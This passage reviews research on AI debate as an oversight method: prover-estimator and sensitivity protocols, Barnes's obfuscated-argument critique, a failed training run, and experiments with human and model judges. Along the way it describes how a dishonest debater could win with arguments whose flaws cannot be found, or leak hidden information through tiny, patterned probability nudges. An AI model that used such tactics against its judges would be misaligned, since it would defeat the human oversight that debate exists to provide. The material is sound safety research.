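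Under these conditions, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these probabilities.

The drawback is that the proposer must produce an argument that a person could, in principle, check from start to finish. For the software example, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to documenting every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. Recursive debate was attractive partly because it spared the proposer that work.

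### Accurate claims that still convey a message

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a side effect of the judge's tolerance. A debater who can misstate each probability slightly without losing can do so in a pattern. In the paper's model, the proposer knows a hidden fact with two possible values and nudges every stated probability up for one value and down for the other. As long as the nudge is smaller than 1/(16d), an honest challenger almost never has grounds to stop the debate, and the proposer's chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. But the nudges bias the outcomes of the steps in a direction that depends on the hidden fact, so anyone who reads enough outcomes can infer it. The amount of information revealed grows with the number of steps times the square of the nudge, until the fact is fully revealed.

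A more natural case is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct and every claim passes the test, but the proposer has also conveyed something nobody asked about.

The argument concerns what information the transcript contains, and the paper does not test whether a real judge would notice the message or change any belief because of it. In the mathematical model, the leak can be very slow. With K = 1, the largest nudge in the safe range is 1/2,400, and if every step is close to a coin toss, revealing a single yes-or-no fact would take millions of steps. Choosing evidence freely, as in the bridge example, probably gives a debater far more room to pass information than tiny errors in probabilities do, but the theorems do not cover it.

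As a partial remedy, the paper also lets the challenger object that the proposer's recent probabilities are biased in one direction. Averaging over N steps lowers the threshold by a factor of √N, so a window of 100 steps can reveal a bias one tenth as large as a single step can. But the judge must check every step in the window, which loses part of the benefit of ruling on a single claim.

### Flaws that nobody can find

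When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters have to split it up, and a dishonest proposer can win with an obfuscated argument. *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes's post on how this problem arose in OpenAI's debates between people, describes arguments too large for a random search to find a flaw, yet so dependent on all their parts that a few flaws would invalidate the whole argument.

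For example, let x be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that widely used encryption depends on it. A dishonest proposer says that x is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least eight of these claims are true. The challenger has run the test and knows that at least one is false, but it can't tell which, so it picks a range more or less at random. The proposer splits that range into ten, and so on. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that does not divide x, so the judge correctly accepts that final claim and rules for the proposer. The proposer doesn't need to know the factors either.

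The human debaters had the same trouble with physics questions, in a messier form. One reader of Barnes's account pointed out that in a debate about a ball attached to a pole, the honest side ended up doubting every component of the argument equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes later wrote that these honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

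A judge cannot safely side with a challenger who says "there is a flaw, but I can't find it", because a dishonest challenger can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge would see the same exchange. Every long argument would fail if the judge believed the challenger, but believing the proposer would reward obfuscation. An honest proposer can avoid this problem if it can convince the judge that the challenger would have found any flaw, as is obvious when the argument is four lines of arithmetic. But that may be untrue, or the proposer may not know whether it is true. *Debate update* points out that the proposer may also know it for a reason it cannot convey in a debate, such as an intuition built on many examples.

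### Pricing the flaw instead of finding it

Prover-estimator debate frees the opponent from having to locate the flaw. In the version of July 2026, the estimator begins by stating a probability that the main claim is true, and each round then runs like this:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
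2. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
3. The program works out how likely these probabilities make the current claim. If the prover named the right direction, it gains on average the difference between this figure and the estimator's earlier one. If it named the wrong direction, it loses that amount.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the estimator's probability for it is the next one in dispute.

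In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so catching a lie late makes up for earlier losses.

For example, an honest prover might make a true claim that rests on three independent pieces of evidence, any two of which would be enough. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 0.30, which the prover contests as too low. If the estimator then gives each piece of evidence a realistic probability of 0.9, the claim's probability comes to 0.97, and the prover gains 0.67. To stay consistent with 0.30, the estimator would have to give each piece a probability of about 0.36. Each of those estimates would be far too low, so the prover could contest any one of them and have the human judge confirm the error.

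An obfuscating prover does much worse. Suppose it splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover cannot gain much, because it has to show that a particular probability is wrong and knows no more than the estimator about where the flaw is. The estimator therefore wins when nobody can locate the flaw, whereas in ordinary recursive debate the proposer would win.

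The same rule can also hurt an honest prover. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims that must all be true. A dishonest estimator can give each one a probability of 0.988, which makes the whole claim about 30% likely. That estimate is far too low, but the estimator is off by only 0.012 on any subclaim the prover might choose, so the prover can hardly prove the claim.

The proof therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. For example, if a claim is true when most studies support it, and two thirds of them do, then ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If all of n subclaims must be true, ρ is n. When the argument is stable and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it makes, an honest prover can always get a small positive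 payoff. A prover that answers wrongly earns less on average whether or not its argument is stable, so stability is needed only to protect correct answers from false rejection.

According to a footnote in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The old definition limited changes in each subclaim's probability given the others, whereas the corrected one limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who have since joined the paper as authors found and fixed the error.

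Even the corrected theorem proves only that a good estimator exists, and doesn't give a working method for training one. Every step of its construction needs the true answers, so nobody could carry it out. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The two debaters must also know roughly the same things. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory gives both sides the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger or very different model. Another commenter asked about human judges with a systematic bias, such as always doubting claims with a negative tone. The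 prover writes and chooses the subclaims, so it could steer towards the judge's blind spots. Irving answered that debate only speeds up a huge evaluation that people could in principle do in full, so if human errors spoil that evaluation, they spoil debate too.

### Barnes's reply

In a comment on the same post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract now refers to mitigating the problem.

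Barnes's reason is that a judge can avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so she never considered that the hard part. The hard part is to reject obfuscated arguments while still accepting long, correct ones, and prover-estimator debate rejects long, correct arguments too unless they are stable. She thinks the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. She adds that the stability assumption excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

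Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, suggested that the result should still change the minds of people who had not seen the problem this way. That seems fair, but it does not answer Barnes's main point, and Irving said he agreed with her comment. The paper suggests using software to check formal proofs of mathematical subclaims and debate to handle claims that rest on uncertain evidence. That would help with mathematics, but not with a long chain of informal reasoning, such as a legal or engineering argument in which every step matters and no software can check the steps.

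Barnes sees two ways debate could still work. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even when the full proof would take many pages, but nobody has that kind of understanding of where the factors of a large number lie.

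### How much checking a sensitive argument needs

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the proposer splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If the challenger can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument.

Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 published papers support an assumption, and that a majority would be enough to justify it. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a challenger who knows nothing about the papers and picks a claim at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the proposer claims only 50 of 99, a single false claim could overturn the conclusion, and a random pick would have just a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The rules let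 the challenger reject such an argument as too sensitive.

The sensitivity of an argument is one divided by the chance that the best random choice of a part hits a false one when the conclusion is wrong. It is 4 in the two-thirds case and 50 in the bare-majority case. Sensitivity is mathematically the same quantity as ρ in the stability assumption. If a debate has d levels, each with sensitivity at most ρ, the procedure catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

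With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, one run of the procedure has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer. One contested claim therefore does not settle the answer, but repeating the procedure many times can. The debaters would have to run it about 191 times to catch a wrong answer with 95% probability, which is far less work than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level.

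This assumes a judge who never errs. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim in each run, and one rejection were enough to reject the whole answer, a correct answer would survive 191 runs only about 15% of the time. Designers could instead compare how often answers fail, but they would then need several hundred runs to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

The protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers each question rather than an average over many, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover it faces, which makes training harder.

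The paper also proves that if the checker can learn about the smallest claims only by asking humans to judge them, no method can need far fewer than ρ^d judgments. In the example with three levels, a checker would need at least 52 judgments to be right 90% of the time. For highly sensitive arguments, the number becomes impractically large, and improving the rules of debate cannot change that. To do better, a protocol would have to use something the proof leaves out, such as the debaters' knowledge of where a flaw is likely to be.

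### Whether every bad argument has a defeater

A defeater is a reply that removes the reason for believing an argument. Debate works well if every bad argument has a defeater that the opponent can find and the judge can understand. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* builds a protocol on this idea, without asking the debaters to split questions into smaller ones. One debater makes a proposal, and then the two take turns replying to each other. After each turn, a person evaluates the new argument as if it would go unanswered. A debater gains one point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument decisively, and the debater whose argument was defeated loses two. A debater who scores with a bad defeater and then has it defeated loses one point overall, so debaters have a reason to use only defeaters that will stand.

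The challenger can still answer the dishonest proposer in the case of the number x, which seems to be a counterexample because nobody can find the factor that would be the decisive reply. It can explain the Miller–Rabin test and show that x is not prime, which refutes the conclusion without locating the error. Or it can argue that nobody could find a flaw in this kind of argument even if one existed, so the failure to find one is not evidence that the argument is sound.

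The first of these replies works only when a question has a quick independent test that the judge can follow, and few questions do. The second can be made against any long argument, including a correct one. An honest proposer would have to answer that the challenger could have found any flaw, which Barnes says an honest debater may be unable to show. The disagreement is therefore about whether debaters who understand an argument can usually convince a judge that they do.

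Research on sensitivity gives a partial answer. When an argument is stable, a challenger can find a flaw by random sampling, so an argument that survives enough sampling deserves belief. When an argument is highly sensitive, sampling is very unlikely to find a flaw, so the protocol rejects the argument for being sensitive. This rule is sensible for arguments made of uncertain human judgments, but it also rejects correct proofs that are highly sensitive.

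Experiments have barely tested how often real arguments are of the hopeless kind. Irving wrote in 2025 that later studies had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and success means very reliable answers rather than a statistically significant improvement on a baseline. Pfau proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook proof that the judge cannot, and they argue over whether the proof of one theorem uses another. A dishonest debater could present a valid proof that is not in the book, so the honest one would have to argue about what a natural proof looks like.

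### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as the oracle, which ruled on the last subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

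Training ran for up to 100 iterations. After each one, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the oracle's answers. After every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers.

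Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the untrained model. Larger versions, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same fluctuations, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5 throughout, although it was given the passage.

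The abstract describes agents that converge on "degenerate strategies", either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The results fit the second description better. The estimator answered 0.5 to everything, which is uninformative, and the prover hardly changed, so it cannot have learned to exploit the estimator.

Guan and Hou regard the failure as structural, because a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium. They may be right, especially since the theorem only shows that a good estimator exists. But their experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. The smallest prover was updated once every five iterations, at most 20 times in total. The models struggled with long passages, and the oracle's rulings were noisy. The estimator was also trained only to match the oracle, whereas in the theory its objective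 is to minimise the prover's gains.

The agents were weak language models with brief training, so the result is evidence only about models like these. The theory is about provers that can answer their own subclaims, but these provers often could not produce relevant ones. The experiment also did not test protection against obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and Guan and Hou built no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend first making the oracle's rulings reliable and training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate. They would test the pair on deep arguments with hidden flaws only once joint training is stable.

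## How well weak judges decide after reading a whole debate

Narrowing a dispute to one claim is worthwhile only if the judge then decides better than after reading the whole debate. Experiments since 2022 show how well judges decide after reading the whole debate, which provides a baseline for single-claim protocols. They don't test those protocols, because no challenger in them picks out one claim for a ruling.

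### Judges who have not read the text

In an early experiment in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people hold debates of one or two turns about long reading passages, but the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) allowed longer debates and used stronger debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended opposite answers to a hard question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, and nearly always began by giving each answer about a 50% chance. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of cases with a human consultant. Debates were also about a third shorter than sessions with a consultant.

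Many of the remaining mistakes looked avoidable. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer missed an important argument or passage. Such omissions would be just as harmful in a single-claim protocol, because a challenger who overlooks the decisive passage may contest the wrong claim. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge ended the debate too early, for instance right after changing their mind, before the debaters could reply. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deceiving a judge as a consultant or at arguing as a debater.

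Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models on the same kind of reading task. They compared debate with consultancy and with a judge who answered without the text. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy after debates. Model judges, which started near chance because they had no access to the story, also improved. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also hid the text from their judge, a language model, and found that training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate.

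All of these judges lacked a text that the debaters had read. Kenton and colleagues tested both judges like these and judges who saw the same material as the debaters. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and either Gemini Pro 1.5 or one of three weaker models as the judge. When only the debaters had the article, judges did better with a debate than without one, but not better than when they read the article themselves. When everyone saw the same material, as in the tasks on mathematics, logic and science, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

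Kenton and colleagues suggest that their results may understate what debate can do, partly because developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly and the judge models may not be used to judging debates. If so, training them to judge might help.

Their most useful result for training comes from debaters that choose which answer to defend. When a consultant chose its own answer, the judge found it equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. Youden's J is then about zero, so a model rewarded for convincing the judge would gain nothing by being correct. Adding an opponent made the judge follow the model's choice less often, so it rejected a few more correct answers but accepted far fewer wrong ones.

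### Controversial claims about COVID-19

Judges in the reading tasks had no opinion about the story beforehand, but people do have prior opinions on many real questions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

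The judges had to decide whether individual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. Rahman and colleagues left out claims that were vague or outdated, or whose wording gave the answer away.

In each session, the judge first marked the claim true or false and gave a confidence level. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds. The judge asked questions after each round and then decided again. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned side. The models could cite web pages, some reliable and some containing misinformation, but the judge could not check them. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

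| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 among sceptics, and the 4.7-point difference is small enough to be chance. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but the groups responded differently to the consultant. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of them were still right at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. This difference between the groups is uncertain, because a statistical test of whether beliefs changed the effect of the protocol was inconclusive.

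The opponent in a debate helped mainly by keeping judges from being talked out of right answers. In the published results, judges abandoned only 15% of their right first answers after a debate, compared with 31% after a consultancy. The opponent made almost no difference to how often judges corrected wrong first answers, which was about 45% of the time after a debate and about 46% after a consultancy.

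Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies.

Practice and better judges could explain some of the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The seven-point gain within debates does not depend on comparing the two, although a less careful group might have gained less.

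These judges were deciding on single, short claims and were still wrong three times in ten after three rounds of argument, so even a short claim can be hard to judge. A single-claim protocol can help only if the challenger finds a claim that is easier to check than the original question.

### Giving a model someone else's beliefs

Rahman and colleagues repeated the sessions with models as judges. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time, about as often as people were. GPT-4o was also the debater, so as a judge it differed from the debaters only in lacking the sources.

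They then gave GPT-4o personas based on the real participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona too. It is odd that imitating the participants made the model more accurate, because half of them were sceptics and people were right only 70.1% of the time. The experiment does not show why this happened.

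The personas didn't make the model decide more like the person it was imitating, at least in debates. It gave the same verdict as the person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. A baseline of 50% is too low for judging these figures, because two judges with accuracies of 70% and 78% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

### People and models facing the same kind of debate

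*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, compares people and models without giving the debaters any hidden text. Its researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one is that the United States funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

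Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of up to 100 words. They wrote each turn simultaneously, so neither had the advantage of replying last. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from an earlier one.

The table shows what happened to judges' first answers, with counts calculated from the published percentages. It leaves out models the researchers instructed to hold a particular belief.

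| Judge and protocol | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41% → 58% |
| People, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 85% → 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 7 of 30 (23%) | 22 of 162 (14%) | 84% → 77% |
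| GPT-4o, debate | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) | 86% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) | 92% → 91% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) | 85% → 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) | 93% → 96% |

As in the COVID-19 experiment, consultancy corrected at least as large a share of people's wrong answers as debate did, but it also turned far more of their right answers wrong.

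The debates may not explain why the 92 people who judged them became more accurate. These judges started below 50% on a choice between two statements, so their accuracy would probably have risen a little even if some had guessed again. No group answered twice without an exchange in between, so the size of this effect is unknown. The judges' final accuracy of 58% is also close enough to 50% that luck could explain the difference.

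Another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people moving from the wrong answer to the right one and only 25 moving the other way. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, so debate probably helped, though by about ten points rather than the sixteen in the smaller group.

People may also have applied some of what they learned to related questions. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement about the same subject. Their accuracy was 51% on the first statement and 58% on the second, but this gain was not statistically reliable.

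Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 gained significantly from debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell six points after debates, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance, but its fall after consultancies was significant.

### Why the models gained less

The researchers' main explanation is that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when they must revise an existing belief. The judge models' training data probably already contained the facts, so the debates gave them little new information. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the judge could learn what happened in the story only from the debaters.

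They also suggest that debate works best when the gap in strength between judge and debaters is moderate. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater, and the small open models were too weak to evaluate its arguments. But people, who presumably had the largest gap, gained the most. The researchers call the explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. A single scale of strength probably can't capture the difference between a person who has never heard of a subject and a small model that has read about it but reasons poorly.

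Starting accuracy may explain much of the contrast without any difference in how well the judges follow a debate. If debate corrects a share c of wrong first answers and costs the judge a share a of right ones, it raises accuracy only when the judge's initial accuracy is below

c / (a + c).

This limit is 77% for the 92 people, who started at 41%, and 63% for Claude Sonnet 4, which started at 85%. If the people had started at 85% and changed their answers at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. At the rates of the larger group of 324, it would have fallen to about 77%, below what Claude Sonnet 4 achieved.

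This is only an illustration, because people who knew more would probably change their minds at different rates and some of the counts are very small. Still, the paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than its data support. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and none of the five models abandoned right answers more often. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected a smaller share than people, but it had only 28 wrong answers to correct.

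### A limit of model judges, or of these ones?

The small open models became less accurate after reading debates. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 63%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68% to 59% and Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%, although only Gemma's fall was statistically clear. The order of the arguments had a large effect. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second, compared with 68% and 27% for Gemma. These two judges were largely choosing whichever argument they read first. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect.

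A small model that judges poorly in one setting can look adequate in another. Qwen2.5-7B matched people in the COVID-19 sessions, where the debaters cited sources and the judge could ask questions.

The researchers' instructions also make it hard to tell what the larger models could do. To produce judges that started out wrong, the researchers told models to hold a true or a false belief about the general subject. Models had to answer from that perspective throughout, but could change their judgment if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that models may have found these instructions contradictory. A judge that stays wrong may be following the instruction to keep its assigned perspective.

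Results under these instructions varied widely by model. Among judges assigned a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. When judges had no assigned belief, however, GPT-5.2 was the only model that gained significantly from debate. Its drop therefore probably reflects how it followed the instructions more than an inability to follow a debate.

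The prompt for the final decision also includes an instruction for judges to use only their earlier belief and the arguments, not general knowledge. If judges without an assigned belief also received this instruction, it could have led them to give up answers they knew were right.

The October 2026 results suggest that debate without new information does little to help a model that already knows most of the answers, and that it can mislead a small model that is sensitive to the order of arguments. Both problems can also affect experiments on single claims, since a judge can already know whether a claim is true, or favour whichever side speaks first. The results do not establish a general limit of weak model judges.

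### More judges

Another possible remedy for a weak judge is to add more judges, which requires no change to the debate. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate did not make them more accurate, though it made them more confident.

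Groups of models gained less. Voting by three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring three copies to agree after a discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Discussion helped groups of seven that mixed different models and personas, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. However, all of these model judges were assigned beliefs, so the results have the same problem with instructions.

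### Using a model in place of a person

Whether these differences matter depends on what the model judge is for. In automated training, a model may be the actual judge, so the experimenter needs to measure its failures. In many experiments, though, the model stands in for a person because people are slow and expensive, and the experimenter has to show that it responds to debate as people would.

GPT-4o and the participants in the COVID-19 experiment were each right about 70% of the time but disagreed on almost a third of the verdicts, so similar overall accuracy is not enough to show that a model judges debates as people do. A debater trained with GPT-4o as the judge could learn to exploit mistakes that people do not make, or to avoid arguments that would have worked on people.

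Human and model judges can also differ in how their confidence relates to their accuracy. In the October 2026 experiments, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned false belief had lower confidence in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Accepting only confident verdicts might therefore work with people but fail badly with these models.

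A knowledgeable model told to be wrong poorly imitates a person who doesn't know the answer. Using a text the model has never seen makes it truly ignorant, but this brings back the information gap, because the judge lacks facts that the debaters have. To study a capability gap, experimenters need problems that the judge often gets wrong by itself. They can then record separately how many wrong answers the judge corrects and how many right ones it abandons, and have people judge a sample of the same debates. To test whether narrowing the dispute helps, they would give one group of judges the whole debate and another a single contested claim from it, and compare both rates.

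## What changes when the judge rules on one claim at a time

No published experiment seems to compare judges who read a whole debate with judges who rule on a single claim from it. None seems to test the rule-then-contest design, in which a challenger contests rulings the judge has already made. The closest experiments test parts of these procedures. In one, a judge could have individual statements checked before giving a verdict. In others, judges ruled only on one alleged error or one piece of evidence, and a fixed rule turned the rulings into a verdict.

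### Letting a judge check a few statements

The experiment in which a checking model misread a question about the Directorate's penalty tested whether such checks make a judge more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents. The experimenter then prepared 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to another's, so a judge needed several facts to answer it.

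Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. Before deciding, it could ask the checking model, also Llama 3.3 70B, about particular statements, and the checking model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each judge decided the same 318 debates several times, with a different limit on questions each time.

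| Questions allowed | Accuracy of the 70B judge | Accuracy of the 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |

Both judges were least accurate with two questions, scoring 7.5 points lower than with none. The larger judge made about 30 mistakes instead of 6, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller judge's drop of 2.8 points with one question could easily be chance. In a further test, the larger judge could ask 20 questions and made no mistakes, but the test covered only 39 debates, too few to show that 20 questions are better than none.

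In about 60% of the debates that the larger judge got right without questions but wrong with them, the error came from rejecting a true or roughly true statement, like the one about the penalty. The smaller judge's usual error was to take a true but irrelevant statement as proof. In the blockade debate, for example, the dishonest side could point out that the state had lost its supply of tin. That doesn't show that the state ended up weaker, because it built an iron industry in response.

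Even an accurate check of one claim may be only weak evidence that a debater is honest. Most of what a dishonest debater says may be true, so suppose the checking model confirms 90% of the claims made by honest debaters and 70% of those made by dishonest ones. If a judge starts out 50% confident that a debater is honest, one confirmed claim should raise that only to 56%, and one rejected claim should lower it to 25%. A judge who treats either result as decisive will do worse than one who weighs it against the rest of the debate.

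These results apply only partly to a single-claim protocol. In that protocol, a challenger who had read the description would choose which statement to contest, and could pick one that matters to the answer. But the weak judge would have to rule on the statement itself, whereas in this experiment a model with the description did so. The larger judge was also right 98% of the time while knowing nothing about the worlds, so the dishonest debaters were probably not very convincing and the checks could do little to improve its accuracy.

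### A false statement and a wrong answer

Judges should be careful with such checks because of an older objection to debate. When two debaters propose different answers and one shows that the other made a false claim, both answers may still be wrong. In the earlier sum, suppose the proposer says 46 and the challenger says 48. The challenger can prove that only six of the numbers are divisible by both 3 and 5, so the proposer's third claim is false, but the correct answer is 47. If both debaters argue badly, a mistake by one of them is little evidence of which answer is right.

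A judge who picks the more plausible answer therefore gives debaters little reason to avoid falsehoods that don't change the judge's mind. An alternative rule is that the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, but this rewards saying as little as possible. For example, suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time, and two debaters disagree about the sum of a long list. One says the sum is 92 and refuses to explain. The other says it is 91, because the two halves add up to 50 and 41. The judge can't check the sum of either half, so the second debater has gained nothing by explaining and has given the opponent two more statements to attack.

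The rules therefore need to make debaters defend a claim once someone contests it. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used rules under which a disagreement over a subclaim started a shorter debate about that subclaim, and the result decided the whole debate. In a later version, the debaters then returned to the original question and could make new arguments, but a debater who had made an indefensible claim was still penalized for it.

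The later version separates the penalty for a false claim from the verdict on the answer. A proposer who reached the correct total of 47 through two miscounts would receive a penalty for the miscounts but could still win on the total. However, the judge has to return to judging the whole question, which contesting a single claim was meant to avoid.

### Ruling on one alleged error

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the single-claim design in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They wanted to compare models on mathematical questions that may be too hard for people to write or grade. One model writes a question and another answers it. The first model then either accepts the answer or alleges a specific error in it.

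The allegation must come with a witness, a demonstration of the error that a judge can check by reading only a short part of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test case, and a mistake in one line of algebra. The two models may debate the allegation. A panel of models that took no part in the exchange then votes to uphold or reject it. If the vote is not unanimous, people decide.

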